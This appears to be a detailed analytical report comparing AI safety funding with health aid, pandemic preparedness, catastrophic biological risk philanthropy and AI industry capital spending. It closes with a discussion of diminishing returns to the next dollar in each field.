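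A 40% cut within months still did a lot of damage, most clearly to HIV programmes. Donor governments paid out $6.2 billion for them in 2025, $2.1 billion (25%) less than in 2024 and the lowest amount since 2007. The United States accounted for the entire drop, while funding from the other governments stayed flat. Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, reported that patients in Uganda and Tanzania were skipping or rationing their HIV medicine, and that some health workers were working without pay.

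Some countries lost almost all their direct American support. In Bangladesh it fell from nearly $80 million to $2 million. In South Africa, which has more people living with HIV than any other country, it fell by 78%. Tuberculosis treatment, sanitation and food aid were among the programmes most often affected by cuts. These figures come from IHME's November 2025 estimates, which its later work has partly replaced, so the exact percentages may have changed.

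The US government has begun to replace the old programmes with agreements that require recipient countries to spend more of their own money on health. By mid-January 2026 it had signed 15 in sub-Saharan Africa. In the earliest agreements, the US pledged half of what the same countries had received in 2024, according to a Center for Global Development analysis reported by Think Global Health.

Earlier research gave little reason to expect recipient governments to fill the gap. Past studies, as Apeagyei and colleagues explain, found that governments cut their own health spending by $0.62 for each extra dollar of aid that passed through them, but did not noticeably raise it when aid fell. This time governments have responded more strongly. IHME estimates that 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending, and that government health spending per person in low-income countries grew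 by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026. Total health spending per person in low-income countries still fell by 3% a year, because aid had paid for so much of it.

The cuts in direct government aid are likely to hit infectious disease programmes hardest. The OECD projects that such aid will fall by 60% for malaria and 57% for tuberculosis between 2024 and 2026. It also projects that health aid will fall by about half in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both of which had an active Ebola outbreak in mid-2026.

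Money is easier to track than its effect on health. The United States has still not released HIV data that would help show how many people have lost treatment, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*. Most claims about deaths therefore rely on models.

### A projection of deaths

Researchers at the Barcelona Institute for Global Health published one of the largest such models in *The Lancet Global Health* in February 2026. They projected at least 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 across 93 low- and middle-income countries, including 2.5 million among children under five. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which helped pay for the study, summarised its design and results.

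The researchers first estimated how aid had affected death rates over the previous two decades. They then used that relationship to project deaths under two scenarios of falling aid. The projection covers all development and humanitarian aid, not only health aid, because food, clean water and schooling also affect how long people live. It starts with a 15.8% fall in aid in 2025 and assumes cuts deepen until the end of the decade.

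The main objection is that the past relationship between aid and deaths may not be causal, or may not hold when aid is cut. Countries that received more aid often changed in other ways too, for example by becoming richer or more peaceful. Statistical controls can remove some of these influences but probably not all. A model based on years when aid was mostly growing also gives little evidence of how governments, charities and patients adapt when aid suddenly shrinks. The rise in African health spending suggests that some do adapt.

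The study's projection could be too high or too low. Total aid fell by 23% in 2025, much more than the model assumed, but IHME estimates that health aid fell by only 12%. If later cuts to health aid are also smaller than assumed, the projection will be too high even if the researchers estimated the effect of aid correctly. But abrupt cuts could do more harm than gradual ones of the same size, because patients cannot safely go without HIV medicine until new funding arrives.

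Other estimates range from tens of thousands of deaths that had already occurred by mid-2025 to tens of millions by 2040. Apeagyei and colleagues attribute the spread to different assumptions and models, though they note that the loss of life is substantial in every estimate. The 9.4 million figure is best read as the result of one set of assumptions about how far aid will fall and how much each dollar of aid reduced deaths.

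## The size of pandemic preparedness

By the broadest count, the world spent about $230 billion on pandemic preparedness in 2022, when COVID-19 was still pushing budgets up. The best-known official estimate of the yearly need is lower, at $31 billion, because it leaves out rich countries and defines preparedness more narrowly. Philanthropy aimed at the worst biological threats is much smaller. Its largest known donor committed a little over $150 million in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

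### Why there is no single total

Many of the people and machines that would detect or fight a pandemic do routine work the rest of the time. *Multilateral Financing for Pandemic Preparedness* (Chalkidou, 2025) gives the example of machines that laboratories buy to diagnose tuberculosis and can also use to detect a new pathogen. An accountant could count all of a machine's cost as preparedness spending, none of it, or some fraction, and no fraction is clearly right. The same is true of the salary of a nurse who vaccinates children now and would vaccinate adults in a pandemic.

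National health accounts, the source of the $10.6 trillion world total, classify spending by service, provider and payer, and have no category for preparedness. WHO and World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture, financing needs, gaps* (2022) describes how OECD statisticians compared the accounts' categories with an official checklist of preparedness activities. Some categories, such as immunisation programmes and disease surveillance, matched the checklist almost completely. Others, such as health ministry administration, matched only in part, because just a small share of that spending goes on planning for outbreaks. The accounts did not cover work on animal diseases, although many new human viruses come from animals.

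Estimates of spending on pandemic preparedness can differ severalfold depending on what they include. If all immunisation is included, an ordinary measles campaign counts as pandemic preparedness. Research grants are a separate set of figures, tracked by a project called Pandemic PACT, which covers research on diseases with pandemic potential.

The choice of year also matters, because spending jumps during a crisis and then falls back. In the OECD's mostly rich member countries, average spending per person reached nearly $140 in 2021 and fell to $101 by 2023, according to the OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities*. Spending still grew by 6% a year between 2019 and 2023, which implies about $80 per person in 2019. From 2013 to 2019, it grew slightly more slowly than total health spending.

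From 2020 to 2022, aid for pandemic preparedness grew by about 32% a year, while aid for basic and primary health care fell by about 15% a year. Chalkidou cautioned that some of this shift may only reflect donors describing similar projects in new terms.

### Estimates of need

In January 2021 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, set up an independent panel on how to pay for pandemic preparedness. That June the panel called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding, and the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) repeats that figure. The money would fund regional and global public goods, such as surveillance networks and the capacity to make vaccines quickly, which protect every country regardless of who pays for them.

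In March 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated the full cost of preparedness outside rich countries at $31.1 billion a year. Of this, $26.4 billion was for work within low- and middle-income countries and $4.7 billion was for regional and global bodies. The two organizations adapted earlier costings by the panel and the consultancy McKinsey, and removed some items they considered less urgent. Surveillance and early warning was the largest part, at $13.3 billion.

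The country figure is about $4 a person. This agrees with a review of ten earlier studies, where those covering everything from prevention to response found a cost of $3 to $5 per person a year. Most of the cost is recurring. Kenya's national plan, for instance, implied $4.35 a person every year for staff and other recurring expenses, and a one-off capital cost of 2 cents a person.

WHO and the World Bank then estimated how much of the $31.1 billion was missing. They assumed that governments already spent 3% of their health budgets on preparedness, and that donors should cover all of the need in low-income countries and up to 60% in lower-middle-income ones. They also assumed that existing institutions could pay for a quarter of the global work. Their figures fit together as follows:

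Existing money ($18.9 billion) + new international money ($10.5 billion) + new domestic money ($1.7 billion) = total need ($31.1 billion)

The result depends heavily on the 3% figure, for which there was little data. If governments spent only 1%, the international gap would rise from $10.5 billion to $12.8 billion. Some of the other inputs are also rough. For direct aid between governments, the analysis used 5–10% of $22.4 billion, which is $1.1–2.2 billion, but reported $0.8–1.6 billion.

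The $18.9 billion is also a poor measure of what countries spent. It includes $14.1 billion from governments and development banks, but upper-middle-income countries alone would have spent over $20 billion at the assumed 3%. The analysis apparently counted their spending only up to the amount they needed, which makes sense for calculating a gap but not for totaling spending.

The $31.1 billion is the total need, and existing money covered about 60% of it. REPPARE's *Closing the Deal* (2026), a critique from a University of Leeds research project, describes the full amount as a funding gap. Its stronger objection is that the investments would be unprecedentedly expensive for international public health. The $10.5 billion of new international money equals about a quarter of all health aid in 2025, and donors would have to find it while they are cutting health aid.

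None of this covers rich countries. The OECD estimated that its members would need to spend $627 billion a year more than they did in 2019 to reach a much broader goal, health systems able to withstand a major shock. About half would pay for health and long-term care workers, including a medical reserve. Patients would benefit from most of the spending in years without a pandemic, so only part of it is preparedness in the usual sense.

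The G20 panel met again in 2025 and set wider targets. The table lists them with the earlier estimates. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Estimate of need | What it covers | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| G20 panel, 2021 and 2025 | International money for regional and global public goods | $15 billion |
| WHO and World Bank, 2022 | Full cost in low- and middle-income countries and global bodies | $31.1 billion |
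| WHO and World Bank, 2022 | New international money within that cost | $10.5 billion |
| OECD | Extra spending on resilient health systems in member countries | $627 billion |
| G20 panel, 2025 | 0.1–0.2% of GDP in every country, including the $15 billion | $110–220 billion |
| G20 panel, 2025 | 0.5–1.0% of defence budgets in richer countries | $12–25 billion |

The target of 0.2% of GDP suits rich countries better than poor ones. Low-income countries already spent 0.65% of GDP on preparedness in 2022, mostly from aid, according to Chalkidou. That was only about $3.50 a person, so 0.2% would be about $1.10, far less than the $3 to $5 needed for the full range of work. A poor country could therefore meet the target and still be badly prepared. The panel recognises that other sources must supplement the money, but the amount the poorest countries need depends mainly on the cost per person,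 which a share of GDP doesn't show.

### Actual spending

The best world totals come from Penn, Morgan and colleagues' *Smart spending to combat global health threats* (2025), an OECD working paper that combined several data sources for the first time. According to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's summary of the results, spending rose from $113 billion in 2016 to a peak of $267 billion in 2021, then fell to $230 billion in 2022, about 2.3% of the world's health spending that year. Elsewhere in its report, the panel gives the peak as $275 billion, a small difference for a measure this uncertain.

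Between 2016 and 2020 the world spent just over $100 billion a year on preparedness, but the panel concluded that it was still largely unprepared for COVID-19. The total may have been too small. It is equally possible that much of what the statisticians counted, such as routine immunisation, did little to stop a new virus, or that too little of the money reached the places that most needed it.

The last explanation has some support, because spending is extremely uneven. Two sources give these amounts per person for 2022:

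| Countries by income | G20 panel | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| High | $122 | $96 |
| Upper-middle | not given | $18 |
| Lower-middle | $2.60 | $5.50 |
| Low | $3.50 | $3.70 |

The gaps between the columns probably come from different ways of averaging. Giving each country equal weight would lower the average for high-income countries, because the United States is both very large and the biggest spender per person. It would raise the average for lower-middle-income countries if populous ones such as India spend little. By the panel's figures, low- and lower-middle-income countries, which have nearly half the world's people, spent roughly $10 billion in 2022, less than 5% of the total.

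Chalkidou reported that outside donors covered 64% of preparedness spending in the average low-income country in 2022, compared with 31% of all health spending. The panel puts the donor share at 78%, perhaps because it used the countries' combined spending rather than averaging each country's share. Preparedness in the poorest countries is therefore more exposed than ordinary care to the aid cuts of 2025 and 2026.

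The newest world total is for 2022, but the OECD has 2023 figures for its members. The United States spent $279 a person, the most of any member, and Germany spent $209. Multiplying by population gives totals of about $94 billion and $17 billion. Since these two countries alone spent more than $110 billion after the emergency had passed, the world total probably remained well above its level before the pandemic.

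American federal biodefence spending is much lower than the OECD's figure of $94 billion. Two estimates for 2023 put it at $23 billion, which includes money for the Department of Defense, and $24.3 billion. The OECD figure also covers spending by states and private payers, and ordinary public health work such as some immunisation programmes, so it and the federal estimates may both be right. The federal total is closer to what most people mean by biodefence.

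### The Pandemic Fund, the vaccine coalition and WHO

The panel's first report led to the creation of the Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in 2022 and makes grants to low- and middle-income countries. By March 2026 it had 67 projects across 128 countries and a portfolio of $11.5 billion, according to the fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026). In the fund's first three rounds of grants, countries asked for more than six times the money available.

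Most of the $11.5 billion comes from outside the fund. The fund has claimed that each dollar of its grants brings in seven more from governments, development banks and other partners. At that ratio, its own grants would be about $1.4 billion over three years, or less than $500 million a year, compared with the $10 billion a year the panel had wanted. Chalkidou called the fund a success but warned against treating such ratios as proof of influence, since some partners might have made the same investments anyway.

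The fund's income is uncertain. By mid-2025 it had pledges of $1 billion towards a goal of $2 billion for the next two financial years, including $667 million from the United States. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) warned that the fund might not remain viable if the American money did not arrive.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. It supports an international goal of having safe and effective vaccines, tests and treatments available within 100 days of identifying a threat. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 strategy, or $700 million a year. IHME later estimated its spending in a year at only $247 million, which suggests that CEPI raised less than it hoped or is spending the money slowly.

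In WHO's emergencies programme, spending on preparedness is hard to separate from spending on response, because the same staff plan for future outbreaks and respond to current ones. The United States, WHO's most powerful member, left the agency in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign and ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fairer access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop using this material.

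Rich countries want users to be able to read the genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. That would make the bargain hard to enforce, because if nobody knows which company used a sequence, nobody can ask it for a share of the resulting vaccine. Developing countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting anything back.

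Talks in July 2026 ended without consensus, and further rounds followed in the autumn. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that by November the member states were aiming to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of governments. The United States, which has the largest preparedness budget, stopped taking part in negotiations on the agreement when it announced its withdrawal from WHO, so a completed agreement would not bind it.

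### Catastrophic biological risk

Very little of this money is specifically for the worst cases, such as an engineered pathogen that spreads as easily as influenza and kills a large share of those it infects. The best available estimate covers only philanthropy. One researcher, under contract to Open Philanthropy, made it by early 2024 in about 40 hours of work. He searched for foundations that funded any of some twenty topics, from influenza to bioterrorism, then set a lower and an upper bound on each foundation's yearly spending and usually took the middle.

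Foundations spent an estimated $1 billion a year on biosecurity, with a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The largest funders were the Wellcome Trust (about $370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). Some of CEPI's money comes from the Gates Foundation, so the upper bound may count that money twice.

Only about 4% of the total went to work aimed at catastrophes. This included better protective equipment, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and checks by DNA manufacturers for orders containing part of a dangerous pathogen. Four funders linked to effective altruism gave nearly all of it, about $43 million a year: Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, Effective Giving $10 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $1.7 million and Founders Pledge $1 million.

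The researcher expected his totals to be right only within a factor of two or three, and readers found mistakes. The first version attributed about 90% of government biosecurity spending to the United States because he had counted a five-year budget request of $88.2 billion as one year's spending. The corrected share was about 25%. This error did not affect the figures for foundations, but readers also found faults in the spreadsheet that divided the foundations' money by topic, and he later revised those results.

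A more basic objection is that the 4% leaves out work that would help in a catastrophe without being designed for one. Vaccine platforms and surveillance networks, for example, would still be useful against a pathogen that came from a laboratory. The researcher agreed, and thought that any attempt to draw a firm line around catastrophic risk would fail. But he argued that general measures might be too slow against a pathogen that spread and killed unusually fast, and that preventing its release or blocking its transmission would then matter more. The $43 million is therefore a fair narrow count of philanthropy in this field, but it doesn't include all the spending that would reduce the risk.

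Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has since expanded its biosecurity grants quickly. It reports $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by about September 2026. That spring it had expected to direct over $100 million for the year, according to a call for proposals in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. The call gave priority to protective equipment and clean air, risks where AI and biology meet, biosecurity policy, and training people for the field. According to the call, the work was urgent because AI and biotechnology were advancing fast and might leave only a short time to reduce the danger from engineered pathogens.

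If the other three funders still gave the amounts reported in the earlier review, Coefficient Giving would provide more than 90% of the four funders' combined total in 2026. As with its AI grants, some of the commitments may cover several years of work, so recipients will probably spend less than $150 million this year.

Governments probably spend more than philanthropists on catastrophic biological risks, but nobody has separated this spending from the rest of biodefence. If 1% of American federal biodefence money went to catastrophic risks, it would come to about $240 million a year, more than all the philanthropy described here. Britain's new AI biosecurity programme, worth £165 million (about $220 million), is also larger than Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments so far in 2026, though the money may be spread over several years.

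International enforcement of the ban on biological weapons has hardly any money of its own. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or holding these weapons but has no inspectorate. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's budget at $1.4 million a year and its staff at four. With so few resources, the convention has almost no independent means of checking whether its members comply. National governments and intelligence agencies do most of the monitoring for violations, so the convention's budget understates the world's total effort against biological weapons.

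No one has published a headcount for pandemic preparedness or for catastrophic biological risk work. Labour statistics record occupations, such as nurse or laboratory technician, but not how much of people's time goes to preparing for outbreaks. Funding allows a rough estimate for catastrophic biological risk work. At $200,000 a person, including overheads, $43 million would have paid for about 215 full-time staff in 2023. If Coefficient Giving's $150 million covers two years of work, it would pay for about 375 full-time staff. Equipment and laboratory costs would lower both numbers, while counting staff in governments, the armed forces and universities would raise them by an unknown amount.

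## The ratios, compared like for like

AI safety donors may commit about $1.85 billion in 2026, and health aid will total about $41 billion, a ratio of roughly 1 to 22. The gap with pandemic preparedness as a whole is several times wider. But philanthropists give far more to AI safety than to work on catastrophic biological risks, the part of preparedness that most resembles it.

AI safety comes first in every ratio in the table. The ranges come from replacing one or both totals with reasonable alternatives. Amounts are for 2026 unless marked otherwise.

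| AI safety compared with | AI safety side | Other side | Main ratio | Range | Definition that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development assistance for health | $1.85 billion | $41 billion | 1 to 22 | 1 to 5 – 1 to 41 | Whose giving counts as health aid |
| All pandemic preparedness | $1.85 billion | $230 billion (2022) | 1 to 124 | 1 to 14 – 1 to 230 | Whether routine health services count |
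| Catastrophic biological risk work | $1.85 billion | About $0.21 billion (philanthropy) | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 – below 1 to 1 | How much government biodefence counts |
| Neglected-disease research | $0.9–1.0 billion (research only) | $4.17 billion (2023) | 1 to 4 or 5 | 1 to 2.5 – 1 to 7 | The cost of company safety teams |
| WHO (with public AI institutes) | $97 million | $2.1 billion (core budget) | 1 to 22 | 1 to 10 – 1 to 35 | Which government units count as AI safety |
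| People whose jobs depend on health aid (2025) | 1,100–1,400 | 440,000–1.1 million | 1 to 300 – 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 90 – 1 to 1,000 | Narrow or wide count of AI safety |

### Health aid

The main ratio is 22 ($41 billion ÷ $1.85 billion). Dividing $39.1 billion, the health aid figure for 2025 in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025), by $1.8 billion also gives 22, but only by coincidence. The $39.1 billion was an early estimate that now looks too low, but it covers a year in which donors gave more than in 2026, and the two discrepancies almost cancel out.

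A ratio of 1 to 22 understates the gap between AI safety funding and health aid. Health aid totals count money that agencies pay out in the year, while the $1.85 billion for AI safety includes the full value of grants that last several years. AI safety organisations can probably spend $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion of donors' money in 2026. Health aid also includes government money, so the AI total should include the $97 million to $218 million for public AI institutes. That gives a ratio between 1 to 29 and 1 to 37, which is the closest like-for-like comparison available. IHME reports health aid in 2023 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap by perhaps another tenth.

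The gap is much smaller without government funding. Private donors gave about $11.9 billion in health aid in 2025, according to IHME's first estimate. The largest donor, the Gates Foundation, raised its contributions by 4%, or $249 million, in 2026, according to Think Global Health. If the others gave as much as in 2025, private health aid comes to about $12.1 billion in 2026. The ratio of AI safety commitments to private health aid is then between 1 to 6 and 1 to 7, or between 1 to 10 and 1 to 12 if AI safety grants count only when donors pay them. This ratio is more informative than the main one for a wealthy person choosing between causes, because it compares the choices of people in a similar position.

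The low end of the range in the table uses the OECD's narrower total, which covers only what member governments spend directly in other countries. The OECD projects that cuts would leave this total between $9.5 billion and $12.5 billion in 2026, five to seven times what donors may commit to AI safety. The comparison is poor because all of that money comes from governments, while most AI safety money is private. Comparing AI safety with the $10.6 trillion of total health spending gives a ratio of about 1 to 5,700, but this is an even worse match because most of that spending pays for ordinary care.

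The gap has narrowed quickly. Healthcare Digital's *Global Health Funding 'Facing Post-Pandemic Challenges'* puts health aid at $64 billion in 2023, when the three main AI safety funds gave about $80 million, a ratio of 1 to 800. By 2025 the ratio was 1 to 78. Some of that change is an artefact, because the 2025 total covers more funders and IHME may have revised its figure for 2023. To avoid the problem of changing coverage, this table follows a single donor, Coefficient Giving, using the amounts it reports for its own commitments.

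| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | All health aid | AI safety to health aid | AI safety to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $49.6 billion | 1 to 295 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $44 billion | 1 to 125 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | $1 billion (expected) | $200 million (at the pace so far) | $41 billion | 1 to 41 | About 5 to 1 |

One grant-maker's AI safety commitments rose from 1/295 of all health aid to 1/41 in two years. Cuts to health aid explain little of this rise, because the 2026 ratio would still have been 1/50 if health aid had stayed at its 2024 level.

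The cuts are still large by the standards of AI safety. Britain alone reduced its health aid by $891 million in 2026, Think Global Health reports, which is almost as much as AI safety organisations can spend from all their main donors. The OECD expects major donors to keep cutting until at least 2028, and IHME forecast health aid of $36.2 billion in 2030, in a report quoted by Devpolicy. Even at that level, AI safety commitments of $1.85 billion would be about 1/20 of health aid, so any further large change in the ratio would have to come from AI safety funding.

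### Preparedness and the worst biological risks

Comparing $1.85 billion with the world's $230 billion of preparedness spending gives a ratio of 1 to 124, but the years don't match. The preparedness total is for 2022, when COVID-19 was still keeping budgets high and AI safety was a much smaller field. The fullest estimate of AI safety money for 2023 was about $125 million, which would make the ratio about 1 to 1,800. If preparedness spending has since fallen back to its 2016 level of $113 billion, the ratio for 2026 is about 1 to 61.

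A bigger problem is that the $230 billion covers a wider range of spending, including routine immunisation, than the $1.85 billion does. An equally broad figure for AI might include every company's spending on computer security and on making chatbots reliable, but nobody has estimated that total.

If the narrow test is applied to both sides, the pandemic side includes only budgets declared for defence against outbreaks and biological attacks. American federal biodefence ($24.3 billion in 2023), the Pandemic Fund (under $500 million a year) and CEPI ($247 million) add up to about $25 billion, which gives a ratio of 1 to 14. The gap must be wider than this, because the sum leaves out dedicated budgets in every other country.

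The order reverses for work on catastrophic biological risk, which receives less money than AI safety. Coefficient Giving committed 5.6 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024, and 5.4 times as much in 2025. For 2026, the ratio is about 5 to 1 if biosecurity commitments, which total $150 million over roughly nine months, continue at the same pace and reach $200 million for the year. Dividing the 2026 figures directly gives 6.7, but this compares a full-year forecast for AI safety with the nine-month sum for biosecurity. A few large grants could change the ratio, since a single AI safety grant of $160 million is about as big as all the biosecurity commitments reported so far in 2026.

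AI safety's lead depends partly on how broadly Coefficient Giving defines its categories. Technical safety research alone, without security and field-building, received 1.5 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025. Including other donors widens the lead. If the three smaller funders of work on catastrophic biological risk still give a combined $13 million or so a year, philanthropy for AI safety exceeds philanthropy for catastrophic biological risk by about 7 to 1 in 2025 and 9 to 1 in 2026.

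These ratios reflect a small group's priorities more than the world's. Coefficient Giving provides most of the money on both sides, and it says it is speeding up its AI grants partly because of a growing expectation that transformative AI could arrive within a few years. Including government spending might reverse the order again. If about 7% of American federal biodefence spending went to catastrophic risks, that money plus philanthropic funding for those risks would match the combined commitments of AI safety donors and the public institutes. No published figure shows whether the real share is above or below 7%.

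### Research, public bodies and people

Most health aid pays for services, so medical research is a closer comparison for AI safety research. Technical workers make up 56% of the 2025 staff lists. If research takes the same share of donors' money, it would account for $560 million to $670 million of what organisations can spend in 2026. Adding $224 million for company safety teams and $97 million for public institutes brings the estimated total to between $0.9 billion and $1.0 billion.

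Research on neglected diseases received $4.17 billion in 2023, so the ratio is between 1 to 4 and 1 to 5, much narrower than the gap with health aid as a whole. Even if all of the $125 million in 2023 had gone to research, the ratio that year would have been 1 to 33.

The cost of the company teams is the least certain part of this estimate and could be anywhere from $63 million to $750 million. The two kinds of research also have different needs, since part of the disease money pays for clinical trials, which involve recruiting and following patients, often at several sites. AI safety experiments need skilled staff and computing but rarely hospitals. Equal budgets would therefore not buy equal progress towards a vaccine and a reliable safety method, even if we could define equal progress.

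WHO is the natural counterpart to the public AI institutes, because both advise governments and develop shared methods. Public bodies that test advanced AI models or assess their risks cost about $97 million in 2026, against WHO's core budget of $2.1 billion a year, a ratio of 1 to 22. Including the same agencies' related work raises the AI total to $218 million and narrows the ratio to 1 to 10. If WHO's core budget is replaced with the $3.4 billion that IHME expected it to pay out in 2025, the ratio is as wide as 1 to 35. The $3.4 billion may be too high for 2026, because Think Global Health reports that UN agencies' payments for health fell by 18%.

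The gap in staff numbers is similar. The British, American and European bodies have perhaps 170 to 270 relevant employees between them, compared with the roughly 7,000 people WHO expected to still employ by mid-2026. But WHO has to cover every major disease in almost every country, while the AI institutes examine a few dozen models from a handful of companies, so a ratio of 1 to 30 could be far too low for the institutes' task or quite adequate. The slow pace at which they can test models would be better evidence than WHO's size of whether they have enough staff.

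AI safety and health aid differ more in staff than in money. In 2025 health aid was 78 times as large as AI safety donations, but it supported roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many jobs as the narrow count of AI safety staff. With the wide count of 2,000 to 5,000 people, it supported 90 to 550 times as many. Much of the difference between the money and staff ratios comes from pay, since an AI researcher in San Francisco costs many times as much as a nurse in a Malawian clinic. The number of health jobs is itself a rough estimate based on assumed costs, so it can't independently confirm this.

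### WHO and the Nature Conservancy

The best-known public comparison is between the AI safety field and single employers. In her article for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi compared the "few thousand" people working on the most important AI risks with the staff of WHO, which has over 8,000 employees, and the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000. She concluded that AI risks are severely neglected compared with many other problems. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a short pitch for the field on a personal web page, reprints the passage in full.

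Qureshi's comparison supports the modest claim that one large organisation in another field can employ as many people as all of AI safety. Her figures imply a ratio of AI safety workers to WHO staff of between 1 to 1.6 and 1 to 4, and rough equality with the Nature Conservancy. With the narrow count of 1,100, which she also cites, the ratio to WHO is about 1 to 7. Qureshi recognises that these ratios don't measure the gap between the fields, noting that the Nature Conservancy is one of many environmental organisations. Her argument would be stronger if it compared whole fields.

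WHO is the better match because its advisory work resembles that of policy researchers and public institutes in AI safety. The Nature Conservancy also has scientists and policy staff, but it protects and manages land too, which is closer to service delivery than to research, because twice as many nature reserves need roughly twice as many wardens. A closer environmental counterpart would be the people who study climate risks and design policies to reduce them. Qureshi doesn't say how many there are, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether AI safety has too few researchers.

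### Spending on AI itself

AI safety also looks small beside the industry it tries to make safe. After first-quarter earnings, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Capital spending is spending on long-lasting assets, here largely data centres and the chips inside them. The total is probably higher now, because in July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and Google's parent company Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

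The ratio of AI safety commitments to the four companies' $725 billion in spending is about 1 to 390. In 2025 it was about 1 to 720, when the main donors gave $566 million and the companies spent around $410 billion. AI safety funding therefore grew faster than the industry's investment, but from a tiny base.

Capital spending is an imperfect measure of AI development. The same data centres run ordinary cloud services and advertising, and they will operate for years after they are built. The total leaves out researchers' salaries and every company other than these four. It also includes some computing that safety researchers use for their experiments.

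Even a perfect figure would measure something different from the health ratios. Comparing AI safety with health aid or biosecurity helps a donor see how resources are spread across problems she might try to solve. But shareholders finance data centres for profit, and would not otherwise have given the $725 billion to malaria control or AI safety. Comparing safety with AI development is a way to judge whether the effort to control a technology is keeping up with the effort to build it. The equivalent for engineered pathogens would be to compare biosecurity with all investment in biotechnology. Malaria has no equivalent, because it does not come from a technology that an industry is developing.

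The answer doesn't follow from the dollar ratio, because the need for safety research doesn't rise in proportion to the number of data centres. Ten thousand more chips running an existing model may create little new safety work, while a cheap change in training that gives models a new ability may create a lot. The ratio would also improve if the companies built fewer data centres, even if nobody hired another safety researcher. The staff estimate for four AI companies avoids some of these problems by comparing numbers of employees instead of dollars. It implies about one safety worker for every 28 other employees, though the companies dispute the count.

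## What more spending would be worth

Health aid receives about 22 times as much money as AI safety. Whether AI safety should receive more depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each field, and the size of a field's budget is only a partial guide to that.

### The value of the next dollar

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gave a mathematical form to the idea that people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, considered areas made up of many separate problems, such as a research field or a campaign for several policy changes. He argued that their benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested:

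Benefit = k × ln(R) + a constant

R is the amount of resources, ln is the natural logarithm, and k measures how much a proportional increase achieves. Each doubling of R adds the same benefit, about 0.69 × k, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve:

Value of the next dollar = k ÷ R

Some historical evidence fits this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what would happen if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt also worked through a hypothetical case in which medical research budgets grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase then buys 0.6 months of healthy life, so a doubling would buy about 14 months.

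The formula closely matches the framework of scale, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt (2014) showed this for a similar model in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. Scale and tractability together determine k, and neglectedness is 1 ÷ R.

If k is the same for AI safety, with $1.85 billion in 2026, and health aid, with $41 billion, the next dollar for AI safety is worth 22 times as much as the next dollar for health aid. That ratio falls to 11 if AI safety funding doubles to $3.7 billion, and to 5.5 if it doubles again. With the 2025 totals the ratio was 78, so one year of growth reduced it by more than two-thirds.

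### Where the argument fails

This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal k, which means that doubling health aid, at a cost of $41 billion, would do no more good than doubling AI safety spending, at a cost of $1.85 billion. Someone who thinks AI could soon kill everyone may believe that, but the budgets provide no evidence for it. If doubling health aid would do 22 times as much good as doubling AI safety spending, the next dollar is worth the same in both fields. If it would do 100 times as much, the next dollar is worth about 4.5 times as much in health.

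The curve may also have a different shape. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that diminishing returns vary in both scale and shape, so a low budget doesn't by itself mean that the next dollar is worth a lot. Cotton-Barratt himself expected the logarithmic rule to fail in very young and very old fields. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If benefits in both AI safety and health grew with the square root of money, with the same constant, a 22-fold gap in funding would make the next AI safety dollar only 4.7 times as valuable as the next health dollar.

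Returns to spending can even rise at first. Suppose a laboratory needs $20 million for specialists and $20 million for computing before it can run a useful test of an AI model. The first $20 million achieves almost nothing without the second, so the next dollar becomes more valuable as the budget grows. AI safety as a whole is probably past this stage, but some of its specialties may still have too few people to be useful.

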